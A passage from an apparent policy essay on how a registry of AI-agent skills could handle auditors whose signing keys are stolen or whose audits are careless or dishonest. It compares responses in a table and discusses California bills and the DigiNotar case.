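Capping each auditor's share of the work keeps any one of them from becoming too disruptive to remove. With random assignment, the registry can enforce the cap without asking anyone. If no auditor could be the sole approver of more than a tenth of the skills, the registry could remove any auditor without a long interruption.

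### Theft, carelessness and dishonesty

A firm whose key is stolen may still be a good auditor. If a registry's only penalty is removal, it will either act too slowly against the thief or punish the firm too harshly.

| | Stolen key | Careless audits | Dishonest audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Suspend the key within hours and keep the firm on the list | Warn the firm, then refuse its new approvals from a set date | Refuse new approvals immediately |
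| The firm's chance to respond | Afterwards; in most cases it should want the suspension | Before removal | Afterwards, since a warning would give it time to sell or backdate approvals |
| Earlier approvals | Keep those that provably predate the theft | Re-audit, starting with the riskiest skills | Refuse them until another auditor has repeated the work |
| Return to normal | A new key, once the firm has shut the thief out | Good results in back-checks | New management at the least, and perhaps never |

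Trusted timestamps help only when a key has been stolen. If the firm's reviewers had been skipping half of each skill for a year, an approval from January is no more reliable than one from December.

The procedure in California's AB 1405 is best suited to careless auditors. It gives a firm written notice and a chance to fix the problem, which is fair when the firm has made mistakes. But if an agency followed the same steps after a key was stolen, the thief would have weeks to use it. SB 813 is more flexible because the state has not yet written its suspension procedures. Those could include an emergency suspension that expires after a few days unless the agency confirms it.

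In the first hours, nobody may know whether the key was stolen or the firm did a bad audit. The registry should then suspend the key first, because that is the easiest step to undo. It can restore the key if the firm's records point to a bad audit.

A theft can also become grounds for removal if the firm conceals it, as DigiNotar did. A registry could state in its terms that an auditor stays on the list during an investigation if it reports a compromised key within 24 hours, but is removed if it conceals the compromise. If the registry removed every auditor that lost a key, auditors would have a strong reason to stay silent, and agents would meanwhile keep loading content approved with the stolen key.
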